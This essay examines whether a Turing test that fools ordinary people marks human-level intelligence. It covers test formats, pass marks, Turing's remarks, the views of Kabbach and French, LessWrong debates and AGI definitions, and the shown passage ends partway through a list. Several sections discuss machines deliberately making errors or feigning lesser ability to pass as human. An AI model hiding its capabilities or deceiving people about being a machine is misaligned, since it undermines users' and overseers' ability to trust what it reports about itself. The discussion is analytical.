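# Is a Turing Test That Fools Average People a Meaningful Threshold for Human-Level Intelligence?

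## How the test works and which people set its difficulty

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as "the imitation game." A person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and then says which is which. In the 1990s, the programs that entered the yearly Turing test competition were easy to spot. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass versions of the test in which ordinary people are the judges. People disagree about whether such a machine has human-level intelligence or is just good at chatting, and the answer depends heavily on which humans "human-level" refers to.

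### The three-party game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first set the game up without a machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator puts written questions to both and at the end declares which is the man. The man tries to bring about a wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the interrogator has to tell machine from human. (Some commentators take this literally, as a machine imitating a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in the collection *The Essential Turing*, finds that unlikely, partly because Turing later gives the human part to a man.)

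A game today runs in much the same way. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) made theirs look like a messaging app. The software matches two participants, makes one the interrogator and the other the human witness ("witness" is Turing's word for either party under questioning), and adds an AI system as the second witness. The interrogator sees the two conversations side by side and sends the first message in each. After that everyone sends one message at a time, of at most 300 characters, and neither witness sees the other's conversation. The machine's replies are delayed according to the length of the messages, so that speed doesn't give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator has to choose one witness as the human, even with no idea which it is, then rate their confidence and give a reason.

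Passing the Turing test is harder for a machine than fooling someone who suspects nothing, because the interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes this point in reply to the complaint that quite stupid programs have long fooled casual users. The human witness is also working against the machine, so a machine that answered "Are you a machine?" honestly would lose at once. The machine also has to hide its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

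The score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Since the interrogator must pick either the machine or the real human, the win rate and the interrogator's accuracy add up to 100%.

### The two-party version

Many experiments drop the second witness, so the interrogator talks to one party and judges whether it was a person or a machine. Temtsin and Bartneck note in *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) that Turing described a similar format in 1952, with a jury judging a single contestant. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, chose this format because it is easier to run and the result doesn't depend on how humanlike the other witness is. It is also closer to life online, where people usually deal with one stranger at a time.

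But a pass in this format supports a weaker conclusion, because the interrogator has no real person to compare the machine with, only an idea of what people are like. The score also depends on how readily the interrogator says "human". Someone who says it to everybody will pass every machine, but in the three-party game the same person would have to reject one of the witnesses. In their later paper, Jones and Bergen say that a model that does well in the two-party test might be easy to mistake for a human, while one that reaches 50% in the three-party test is indistinguishable from one.

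A little algebra shows why 50% doesn't have the same meaning in the two formats. Let *h* be the share of real people whom two-party interrogators call human, and *m* the share of machine conversations in which they call the machine human. If half the witnesses are people, the interrogators are right in this share of cases:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-m)$$

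Interrogators do no better than chance only when *m*, the rate at which they call the machine human, equals *h*, the rate at which they call real people human. In the 2024 experiment, they called the language model GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. In an even mix of the two, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, slightly better than chance, so the 54% alone does not show that GPT-4 passed. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, therefore requires a machine in a two-party test to match the human rate. For example, a machine at 50% would fall short if real people got 75%.

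Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran the same small language model through a two-minute test with one chat window and a five-minute test with two. When the model had a persona prompt (written instructions on what kind of person to imitate), interrogators were right 44% of the time with one window and 71% with two. Without the prompt, the figures were 68% and 93%. The gap is large and in the direction one would expect, but it can't all be attributed to the second window, because interrogators in the two-window test also had more than twice as long, a bonus for a right answer, and a quiz beforehand that screened out inattentive people. No group had more than 41 people, and the one-window test included no human witnesses, so nobody knows how often its interrogators would have called a real person human.

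### Three people behind "the average human"

When someone says that a machine "fools the average human", "average human" can mean any of three people: the interrogator, whom the machine has to fool; the human witness, with whom the machine competes; or what might be called the reference human, the person or group whose ability serves as the standard for "human-level". The reference human takes no part in the game and matters only afterwards, when somebody says what a pass proves.

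In a 1948 report, which Temtsin and Bartneck discuss at length, Turing described an early chess version of the game. A person, C, would play against either another person, A, or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator carries out by hand. A and C were both to be "rather poor" players, and Turing thought that C might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he had.

If C, the judge, were a grandmaster, C might recognise the habits of the machine's rules within a few moves, and the machine would fail. If C remained a weak player but A, the human opponent, were a grandmaster, A and the machine would play at such different levels that C would have a good chance of telling them apart. The same machine could then fail again with its rules unchanged. In Turing's original set-up A is a rather poor player, so a pass would suggest that the machine plays at about that level, not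 that it could challenge a champion.

Temtsin and Bartneck think Turing chose a weak human player deliberately, because a weak player thinks more like the paper machine. The machine worked by searching through possible moves, and weaker players rely more on search than strong players, who rely more on recognising familiar positions. This is an interpretation, and Turing doesn't give this reason himself, but it shows how much the organiser can affect the test's difficulty by choosing who takes part.

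*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a version of the game for any programs that can exchange messages. One program imitates another, called the target, and a "distinguisher" tries to tell them apart. An imitator is only ever indistinguishable from its target to a particular distinguisher, and a better one may be able to tell them apart. In the familiar Turing test, humans fill both the target and distinguisher roles, which makes it easy to forget that these are separate choices.

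Their experiments suggest how much the result depends on the judge. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude had to tell the imitation from the real thing, Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn of conversation and 90% after three or more. When the much smaller Ministral 8B was the judge, Gemini fooled it nearly every time, regardless of the number of turns. Language models played every role, so the numbers don't apply to people, but the pattern suggests that a longer test is harder to pass only when the judge knows how to use the extra time.

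Jones and Bergen point out that, with human interrogators in a chat, the game measures how human a witness is only indirectly, by how well the witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. "Humanlikeness" here means this fit, which is different from ability. A stronger human witness makes the machine look weaker in chess, but a brilliant one might not help at all in conversation, because an interrogator who expects people to be vague about the capital of Burkina Faso could well mistake the witness who knows it for the machine.

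Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" but, as Jones and Bergen observe, gave no other details about where the participants should come from or whether they should be laypeople or experts. Jones and Bergen used laypeople as both interrogators and witnesses. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the choice of judge implicitly sets a standard, even when the game has no human witness. An ordinary person having a friendly chat compares the machine with other ordinary people, while an AI expert who probes it aggressively compares it with an "ideally" intelligent human, one who has most or all of the features that experts count as part of intelligence. That seems right as a description of how people judge, but it doesn't settle which judges to listen to. A machine meets what may be called the average-human standard when it matches an ordinary person, and it meets the gifted-human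 standard only when it matches highly able or expert people.

### Two pass marks

The best-known pass mark, a 30% win rate for the computer, comes from a prediction Turing made for about the year 2000. He believed that by then computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The computer would therefore win at least 30% of the time, and many later discussions took this figure as the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the prediction with the test itself, in which the percentage and the time are both adjustable. Jones and Bergen, in the 2024 paper, call the 30% mark arbitrary.

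They prefer indistinguishability: the interrogators should do no better than if they tossed a coin, which in the three-party game means the machine wins about 50% of the time. The gap between this mark and Turing's 30% is bigger than it may look. Suppose an interrogator detects the machine in a share *s* of games and guesses in the rest. The interrogator's accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals 70% when *s* is 40%. So interrogators still detect a machine that only just fulfils Turing's forecast in four games out of ten, whereas these same interrogators never detect one at the 50% mark. Giunti's comparison of the marks is consistent with this, since 30% is six tenths of the 50% that a perfect imitator would score.

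Turing's paper also suggests a different standard. He asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with a man pretending to be a woman, and Copeland treats that comparison as part of the scoring. If men fooled the interrogator in, say, 35 games out of 100, the machine's target would be 35%. Few people score the test this way, and I can't say for certain which standard Turing would have chosen.

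Chance matters a good deal when there are few games. A machine with a true win rate of 30% will win at least five games out of ten about 15% of the time, but will almost never win at least fifty out of a hundred. In Rahimov and colleagues' two-window test, the model with the persona prompt won 9 of 31 games, or 29%, and one more mistaken interrogator would have put it above Turing's mark.

A 50% result is ambiguous, because interrogators who aren't paying attention will also score 50%. To check for this, Jones and Bergen include ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If the interrogators can't beat chance against ELIZA, the experiment provides no evidence about the better machine.

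A machine can win well over 50% of the time without any flaw in the experiment, if it fits the interrogators' picture of a person better than the actual person does. Rahimov and colleagues, however, regard such a win rate as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment, since a machine shouldn't be able to beat humans at being human. A machine that wins this often is not strictly indistinguishable from a human, because anyone who knew about the pattern could reverse the interrogators' verdicts and be right most of the time.

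### From a pass to intelligence, and from there to research

The first of two inferences people draw from a pass is that a machine that fools average people has human-level intelligence. The encyclopedia partly supports this, saying that a machine that survived such questioning over many trials would give at least a prima facie reason to think it intelligent. Copeland goes somewhat further and calls success arguably sufficient for thinking, though not necessary, since a machine that thinks might still be recognizable as a machine in conversation. Neither claim specifies how intelligent the machine is, or compared with whom.

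The second inference is that an AI with human-level intelligence could do difficult research, and in particular could start rapid self-improvement, in which an AI system makes better AI systems, each faster than the last ("foom" in forum slang). The argument is that people build AI, so a machine as intelligent as people could build it too. But the people who build AI are not a random sample of the population. If "human-level" means the level of an average person in the first inference and that of a capable AI researcher in the second, the second inference doesn't follow from the first, because the average person couldn't do the research.

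## Turing's standard: a mediocre brain and an average interrogator

Turing never said outright what kind of person should set the standard for machine intelligence. But between 1943 and 1952 he made several remarks about how clever the machine had to be and who should judge it. Nearly all of them suggest someone unexceptional, though some are better evidence than others.

### What he wrote and said, 1943 to 1952

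Turing's earliest remark on the subject, made during a 1943 visit to Bell Laboratories, sounds like a joke. According to Andrew Hodges's biography, he told colleagues there that he had no interest in developing a powerful brain and wanted "just a mediocre brain", something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the laboratory's parent company. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, takes this literally, as meaning that Turing wanted to model the minds of ordinary people, not geniuses. The setting makes the remark hard to take so literally. In a longer version on the quotation website AzQuotes, Turing says it in the cafeteria, in a high-pitched voice that carries over a crowd of junior executives hoping for promotion. The president of AT&T was also hardly average by the usual measures of success. The remark is decent evidence that Turing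 wasn't after a genius, but poor evidence that he had the population average in mind.

The 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", ends with the chess game between "rather poor" players, which Copeland identifies as the first, restricted form of the test. In the same report, Turing compared an infant's cortex to an "unorganised machine" that suitable training could organise, and he wrote that people realise the potential of human intelligence only with a suitable education.

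Turing's 1950 paper describes the interrogator only as "average" but says more about how the machine should play. It should answer as a man naturally would. If the interrogator sets it sums, it should make deliberate mistakes, because its "deadly accuracy" would reveal that it is a machine. The mistakes must also be suitable, and Turing remarks that a faulty machine would probably give itself away by choosing the wrong kind. The wrong sum in his sample exchange is well chosen because it is exactly 100 too low, as it would be if somebody forgot to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds.

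A wrong sum of this kind doesn't mean the machine can't add. Turing separates "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine do something its designers didn't intend, from "errors of conclusion", where it outputs something false. A machine that is working perfectly can still make errors of conclusion, for instance by generalising wrongly from experience, as people do. He had linked error to intelligence more bluntly in 1947: "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

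But the witnesses in Turing's sample dialogues are not uniformly mediocre, and plenty of average people would do worse. One declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge because it "never could write poetry", and then finds a simple checkmate in fifteen seconds. Another has apparently written a sonnet and defends its wording under questioning. It says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind that comparison, the witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

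Inferring a precise level of ability from these examples would be rash. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the paper as closer to propaganda than to a "penetrating contribution to philosophy". He recalled that Turing wrote it quickly and read it aloud with the occasional giggle. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, also stresses that the paper is more playful than the sober benchmark people later made of it.

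Turing made his clearest statement about the judges in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). He and Braithwaite debated the question with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. They recorded the discussion on 10 January 1952, and the BBC broadcast it four days later. Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. The machine had to fool a considerable proportion of the jurors, who "should not be expert about machines". Each jury would judge many times, sometimes with a real man as the witness, so that jurors couldn't simply answer "machine" every time. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including pauses and spelling mistakes.

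Turing was also less hopeful than his famous 1950 forecast for the year 2000 suggests. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports his 1952 estimate that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. Its author, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, concludes that Turing never predicted a pass by the turn of the century. The two forecasts are consistent if the first was about a five-minute game that the machine would still usually lose, and the second was about holding up under unrestricted questioning. On that reading, Turing thought the full test was much harder than a short chat, even with laypeople on the jury.

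### Enough to show thinking, but not required for it

Turing said in the broadcast that he did not want to define thinking and didn't see why anyone needed to agree on a definition. The 1950 paper offers only a "criterion". Copeland insists that this is not a definition, because Turing himself raises a case that rules one out. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, so it would stand out in conversation and fail the test. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", and replies only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well.

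This is why Copeland treats a pass as sufficient but not necessary for thinking. He compares it to spontaneous breathing, which is enough to show that someone is alive, though a person can be alive without it.

Proudfoot takes Turing's main message to be that computers should be held to the same standard as people. People conclude that others think from ordinary dealings with them, without examining their brains. Turing makes a similar argument against Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt. Turing answers that if only felt emotion counts, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks either, and that people usually avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

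Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks includes people who could never write poetry, and this is probably the best argument for a mediocre standard. If a mediocre person counts as a thinker, it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. The argument works for Turing's question of whether machines can think, but not for whether they can do research, because we don't assume that everyone can.

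Some critics deny that passing is even sufficient. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a gigantic table that listed a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to some length. (The philosopher Ned Block published a version in 1981 and usually gets the credit.) The machine would pass by looking up its answers, and presumably it wouldn't think. Copeland replies that the example would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible world, but that Turing needed his claim to hold only in the actual world, where nobody could build the table. If each character of a 300-character message, the limit in Jones and Bergen's game, left only two sensible choices, the table would need about 10<sup>90</sup> entries for the interrogator's first message alone, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

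Copeland's reply answers the objection based on the table, but not the objection that some other method might pass with little thought. If a practical method of that kind could fool a lay jury for five minutes, then passing under those conditions would not be sufficient in the actual world either. Whether one exists is a question for experiment, and the answer could change with the length of the game and the skill of the jury.

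### Kabbach's case for the normal mind

Kabbach argues from Turing's scattered remarks that the test was always about the ordinary mind. He starts from two meanings of "intelligence". In the older sense, it is a faculty that all people share. Descartes wrote that even the most dull-witted men can put words together to make their thoughts known, while no animal can, however gifted. In the newer sense, people have more or less intelligence and can be ranked by it. Kabbach traces this sense, which underlies IQ tests, to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Turing uses "think" and "be intelligent" as synonyms, which fits the older sense. Kabbach quotes the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who points out that a father who calls his son intelligent usually means more than that the boy can think.

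On this reading, passing the test shows that a machine can think, but not how well it thinks compared with other thinkers, so "human-level" is a misleading label. The texts mostly support Kabbach, although Turing does also compare the intelligence of people and machines. In the 1950 paper, he allows that for any given machine there might be cleverer men, and then other machines cleverer than those men.

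Kabbach next uses upbringing to connect a faculty that everyone has to the behaviour of an average person. The faculty becomes visible only after an education, as Turing said in 1948, and people educated in different places behave differently. Kabbach compares this with language. Speaking English is a good sign that someone has the human faculty of language, but it isn't a requirement for having it. He argues that the imitation game tests for one local form of intelligent behaviour, the one typical of the players' community.

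This is the weakest step in the argument. If every person has the faculty, the machine could be modelled on anyone, including a genius. The reason to prefer a typical person seems to be the practical one that interrogators most easily recognise such a person as human. Kabbach himself ends by using this point against the test, since he thinks there is "more to being human than to being normal".

Kabbach also reads "average interrogator" in an unusual way. Copeland and most others take the phrase to mean a layperson, someone without training that would help in the game. Kabbach notes that Turing wrote "an average interrogator", in the singular, and spoke of using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. On his reading, the average interrogator is a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's verdicts. Kabbach places this idea in the tradition of Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century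 astronomer and statistician who treated differences between people the way astronomers treat errors of measurement, as scatter around a true value.

Both readings can be right, as Kabbach says, but they allow different things. Suppose half of the interrogators identify the machine 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The mean is 70%, Turing's figure, but no interrogator performs at that level and the machine seldom fools the better half. A panel of AI researchers also has a mean, so the statistical reading doesn't by itself require ordinary interrogators. For that requirement, Kabbach needs Turing's 1952 remark that jurors should not be experts.

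The averaging does help with an objection that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raised in 1995. They argued that because the interrogator always has to call one player the machine, half of humanity would fail if only people played. Kabbach answers that interrogators go by what seems normal to them, which varies with their experience, rather than really detecting humanity. In an online thread he cites, one user proposed catching machines with a reference to September 11th, on the assumption that any human would get it. Another user replied that about 70% of the people on Earth would not.

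Finally, Kabbach separates two projects. Turing wrote to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical uses of computing. Kabbach reserves the name "artificial intelligence" for that project of modelling normal human behaviour, including its mistakes. He calls systems that aim at correct or exceptional behaviour "artificial smartness". His main example is spelling. Everyone agrees on what perfect spelling is, but hardly anyone achieves it. In one study he cites, only 10.7% of native speakers' essays in two standardised exams were free of spelling mistakes. Businesses, however, want chatbots that spell correctly.

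A human can also lose the game by knowing too much. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, judges repeatedly took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who studied later contests, advise human witnesses not to show that they know a lot.

### Did chatbots turn out too smart to pass?

Kabbach therefore concluded that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass. He pictures a system that, as it improves, is first too bad to seem human, then good enough, and finally too good. It might pass for a while at the middle stage, but it should pass less and less often as it gets smarter.

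He limits the prediction to what developers aim for, not what the models could be made to do, and he grants that a chatbot meant to go undercover in an online forum might do better to be ordinary. He also expects models to have no trouble acting ordinary on topics where the normal answer is the correct one. But he thinks that on other topics they would need training on normal people's mistakes, and that finding out what those mistakes are is "quite a scientific challenge".

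That part of the prediction has held up poorly, because language models passed without retraining once researchers prompted them to act ordinary. It holds up better as a claim about chatbots' default behavior, since the small model that Rahimov and colleagues tested was much easier to spot without its persona prompt.

Kabbach seems to have underrated how easily a capable system can act less capable. A model that writes perfect English has also learned from many careless messages and can write one on request. In 1950, Turing had already described a machine that can add but pretends it can't. There is also little reason to expect a model to leave the middle zone as it improves, because playing an average person is itself a skill and may improve too.

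His distinction still helps us judge what a pass means. A machine that passes by hiding its abilities may be far more or far less capable than the person it imitates. One program in the 1991 contest used carefully calculated typing errors to seem human. Fostel, a critic quoted by Kabbach, remarked that such errors are not a convincing step towards intelligence.

### French's seagulls

The psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he objects that the test detects only "culturally-oriented human intelligence", the kind that belongs to people who have lived a particular sort of life.

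He explains this with a parable. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Anything that passes this test can fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would fail it, and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere would too.

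French then shows how an interrogator could catch any machine that hadn't lived as people do. The interrogator asks what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. Examples include how good a name "Flugly" is for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, and how well dry leaves would do as a hiding place. Most people find "Flugly" fine for the bear, because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly", but hopeless for the film star. The word isn't in any dictionary, and French thought it virtually impossible to program all the associations behind such judgments. Before the test, the interrogator puts fifty to a hundred of these questions to a sample of people. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human whichever comes closer to the sample's average.

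The questions would also expose physical differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. French imagines a person who has eyes on the knees but is otherwise like everyone else. This person would have different associations with long trousers and with falling off a bicycle.

The usual reply, that Turing claimed only sufficiency, is right about Turing but doesn't answer French, who had granted sufficiency from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, calls the charge of chauvinism "completely beside the point" because Turing never said that only things able to converse with people could be intelligent. French's real complaint is clearer in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), which describes a "Rock Test" that certifies as strong anyone who can lift a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands. Passing is a sufficient condition for strength, but the test is useless because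 nobody will ever pass it.

The Turing test, as people usually run it, has avoided the Rock Test's problem, since machines with no experience of bicycles or teddy bears have passed it. One likely reason is that the interrogators were laypeople who hadn't polled anyone beforehand. Another is that language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them second-hand access to many of the associations French had in mind. Passing in front of lay judges doesn't show whether those associations would be enough to fool French's prepared interrogator.

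French's interrogator is almost the opposite of Turing's lay jury, but the questions measure how typical a witness is and are not difficult in the ordinary sense. A brilliant person from another culture could fail them, and French says that many perfectly intelligent people would, including people with disabilities or unusual ways of life. An expert judge can therefore make the test harder and still be comparing the machine with the average person, not with the ideally intelligent human that Rapaport suggests.

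Proudfoot mentions that Turing allowed the machine to pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of local culture, whereas French assumes that everyone in the game shares one culture. This pose wouldn't help much in a three-party game against a local witness whose answers match the poll. But the result is meaningful only if the participants share some background. In Kabbach's extreme example, the interrogators know no English and both witnesses write only in English, so the interrogators can only guess and any machine would pass.

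French also objects that intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders through sparrows, dogs and monkeys to eight-year-old children and adults, but the test doesn't measure degrees. This bears directly on the phrase "human-level". The reply about sufficiency doesn't answer this objection, because an eight-year-old and a professor are both human and both think, so a machine that perfectly imitated either one would get the same result.

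## Average or gifted: the arguments for each standard

On 21 May 2013, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed defining a general intelligence as one that doesn't behave stupidly in situations that are new to it. His post, *General intelligence test: no domains of stupidity*, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Readers argued in the comments about which humans a machine ought to match, and one commenter's answer contains most of the arguments people still use.

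### The exchange on LessWrong

The commenter said people tend to forget the human witness when they think up ways to catch a machine. One popular trick is to ask the witness what question they would put to a Turing test candidate, which is supposed to confuse a program but not a person. The commenter asked whether anyone had tried this, in writing, on their grandfather or on a barely literate goatherd in Pakistan. Another reader added that "uh, I don't know" is a human reply, since the witness has to appear human but needn't appear intelligent. The first commenter also expected college students to produce very different results from people drawn at random from the whole world, so on this view "the Turing test" is a name for many tests of different difficulty.

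"Human-level", the commenter went on, should refer to an average person and not to "educated gifted people". A machine that passed against average people would be interesting, at least historically. But it might not be powerful enough to "foom", or to do many theoretically interesting tasks, because a lot of people can't do them either. The commenter thought that many less privileged people had few interesting abilities that machines lacked, "apart from recognizing tanks and cats on pictures". (That exception didn't last long. In 2015 a vision model did better than estimated human performance at classifying objects, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.)

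The alternative was a test in which the machine had to convince the best AI researchers that it was one of them. The commenter saw little use for that, because if such a machine existed we would probably know "just by looking out the window" before anyone had set up the test. The commenter preferred a test against average people "in the civilized world", as the lowest level at which a chatbot would transform people's dealings with each other. (The lowest level may be lower still, since a person who suspects nothing is easier to fool than an interrogator.)

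The commenter's position is consistent, though it uses two standards. It compares a machine with the average person to decide whether the machine is "human-level", and with a gifted person to decide whether it can do what people most hope for or fear from AI. On this view, a machine can be human-level and still unable to do any of those things.

The researcher test also has a weakness that the commenter didn't mention. Sounding like an AI researcher for an hour is different from doing AI research, and another reader in the thread made the general point that describing an action well is often much easier than performing it. A machine might pass because it had sensible opinions about other people's papers, even if it couldn't write one, and a machine that did excellent research might fail because it didn't chat like a colleague. Finding out whether a machine can do research requires looking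 at its research, which is roughly what looking out of the window means.

### The case for the average person

If "human-level" meant the level of someone who can found a scientific theory, nearly all humans would be below human level, and the phrase would make no sense. Readers of *The flawed Turing test*, an earlier post by Armstrong, argued about a practical version of this problem. Some wanted to ask machines to make a video or compose music. A commenter objected that most people would say they had no ear for music, and saw no reason to hold computers to a higher standard than humans. In the later thread, a reader compared the people in a Turing test to the control rats in a drug trial. The people are there to keep the experimenters from setting silly standards for the machines, so they can't fail the test.

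Like Turing's polite convention, this supports a modest standard for calling a machine intelligent, but says nothing about what the machine could do.

The average person is also a steadier standard. Scientific American recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, and dismiss the machine's new skill as mechanical. People saw chess as weaker evidence of thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the standard is a gifted person, a critic can always name somebody more gifted, while the median adult's abilities stay roughly the same.

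Some of that redrawing was reasonable, though. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. This showed that a machine could play chess that well without being clever in other ways, which had been natural to doubt, so people stopped using chess as a proxy for intelligence. They could stop using conversation as a proxy for the same reason.

### The case for the gifted person

The achievements that make people care about human-level AI are mostly the work of a few people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), accounts for this by using two standards. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg describes "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating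 new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his date for human-level AI depends on which standard is used.

Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. A machine that performed surgery only as well as the median adult would be no use to a hospital, as the median adult can't perform surgery.

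The surgery example depends on training as much as on talent, and the word "gifted" tends to obscure the difference. Many people of ordinary ability become competent at difficult jobs after ten years of practice. One of the LessWrong readers made a similar distinction between knowledge (how many environments an agent has already adapted to) and adaptability (how quickly it adapts to a new one). In that reader's view, an AI can take over the jobs of knowledge workers once it has their knowledge, but it needs adaptability to take over the job of producing knowledge workers.

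This weakens the first commenter's doubt about what an average-level machine could do. An average person has time to train for one or two careers. A machine that learned no better, but had time to train for hundreds, would be far more useful. Whether it could also make discoveries depends on how much of discovery comes from training and how much from rare talent, and the LessWrong exchange doesn't settle that.

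Even among gifted people, few can do AI research. In a country with 100 million adults, a million are above the 99th percentile, and most of them couldn't improve a language model. The forecasting group AI Futures therefore measures AI against researchers directly. Todd lists its milestones, including a "superintelligent AI researcher". This system's lead over the top human researcher at the leading AI project would be twice that person's lead over the project's median researcher, who is already highly selected.

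If the gifted standard applies to all fields at once, it has the opposite fault from the average standard. It is too high, because no human meets it. The best physicist is unlikely to be a great composer as well. A machine that met this standard would match the most able people alive in every field, and "superhuman" would be a more natural word for it than "human-level".

An AI could meet one standard without meeting the other, however. Todd points out that an AI could be superb at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs, and that such a system might still transform society. It would fail the average-human standard in most areas but meet the gifted-human standard in the area that mattered. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that silly errors don't prove a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind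 of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability elsewhere.

### Nobody is average at everything

The average-human standard seems easy to apply, by testing a machine on many abilities and checking whether it reaches the median on each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes roughly this. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system and a large sample of people would do the same tasks, and the system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. The paper describes a system above the median on all ten as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample.

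That is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer than half of all people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the share would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024},$$

or about 0.1%. In reality people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each score then behaves like the difference between a random draw of its own and a single draw common to all ten. A person is above the median on everything only when the common draw is the smallest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven, or about 9%.

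So, on these assumptions, a machine that was slightly above average at everything would be doing what only one person in eleven does. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would then apply to ten people in eleven.

Real people are good at some things and bad at others. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post observed that an average mathematician can't compose music and an average musician can't do calculus. Another reader suggested looking for a pattern of inability. No single failure shows that a witness is a machine, but a witness who fails at everything on a long and varied list probably is one. Armstrong moved towards a similar idea in the same discussion, asking mainly that a machine not be extremely stupid in any area where humans have minimal competence. This standard is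 a minimum rather than an average, and it has the advantage that most people would meet it.

The meaning of "average" also depends on the population. Within a few paragraphs, the LessWrong commenter went from a goatherd in Pakistan to average people "in the civilized world", which would be a different test. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma, because many real tasks rely on knowledge people acquire in school. That reason is sensible, but the sample leaves out adults with less education, so it doesn't represent the whole adult population.

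The gap between the average adult and a college graduate is modest in the United States and would be much larger worldwide. According to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), 9% of American adults aged 25 and over have no high-school diploma, and 37% have at least a bachelor's degree. The median American adult attended college but left without a degree. *Have We Reached AGI?* set out to compare chatbots with the average American, then chose graduates as a key benchmark for tasks that need advanced knowledge.

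Someone who replaces "average adult" with "average graduate" raises the standard a good deal without saying so. If more schooling always meant a higher score, the median graduate would stand at about the 81st percentile of all adults (the 63% who aren't graduates plus half of the 37% who are). The true figure is lower, because schooling and ability don't match perfectly.

### Which human each definition of AGI uses

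The best-known definitions of AGI differ in the same way. In the "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by how well they perform and by how general they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels of performance:

- Level 1, "Emerging", is equivalent to unskilled humans.
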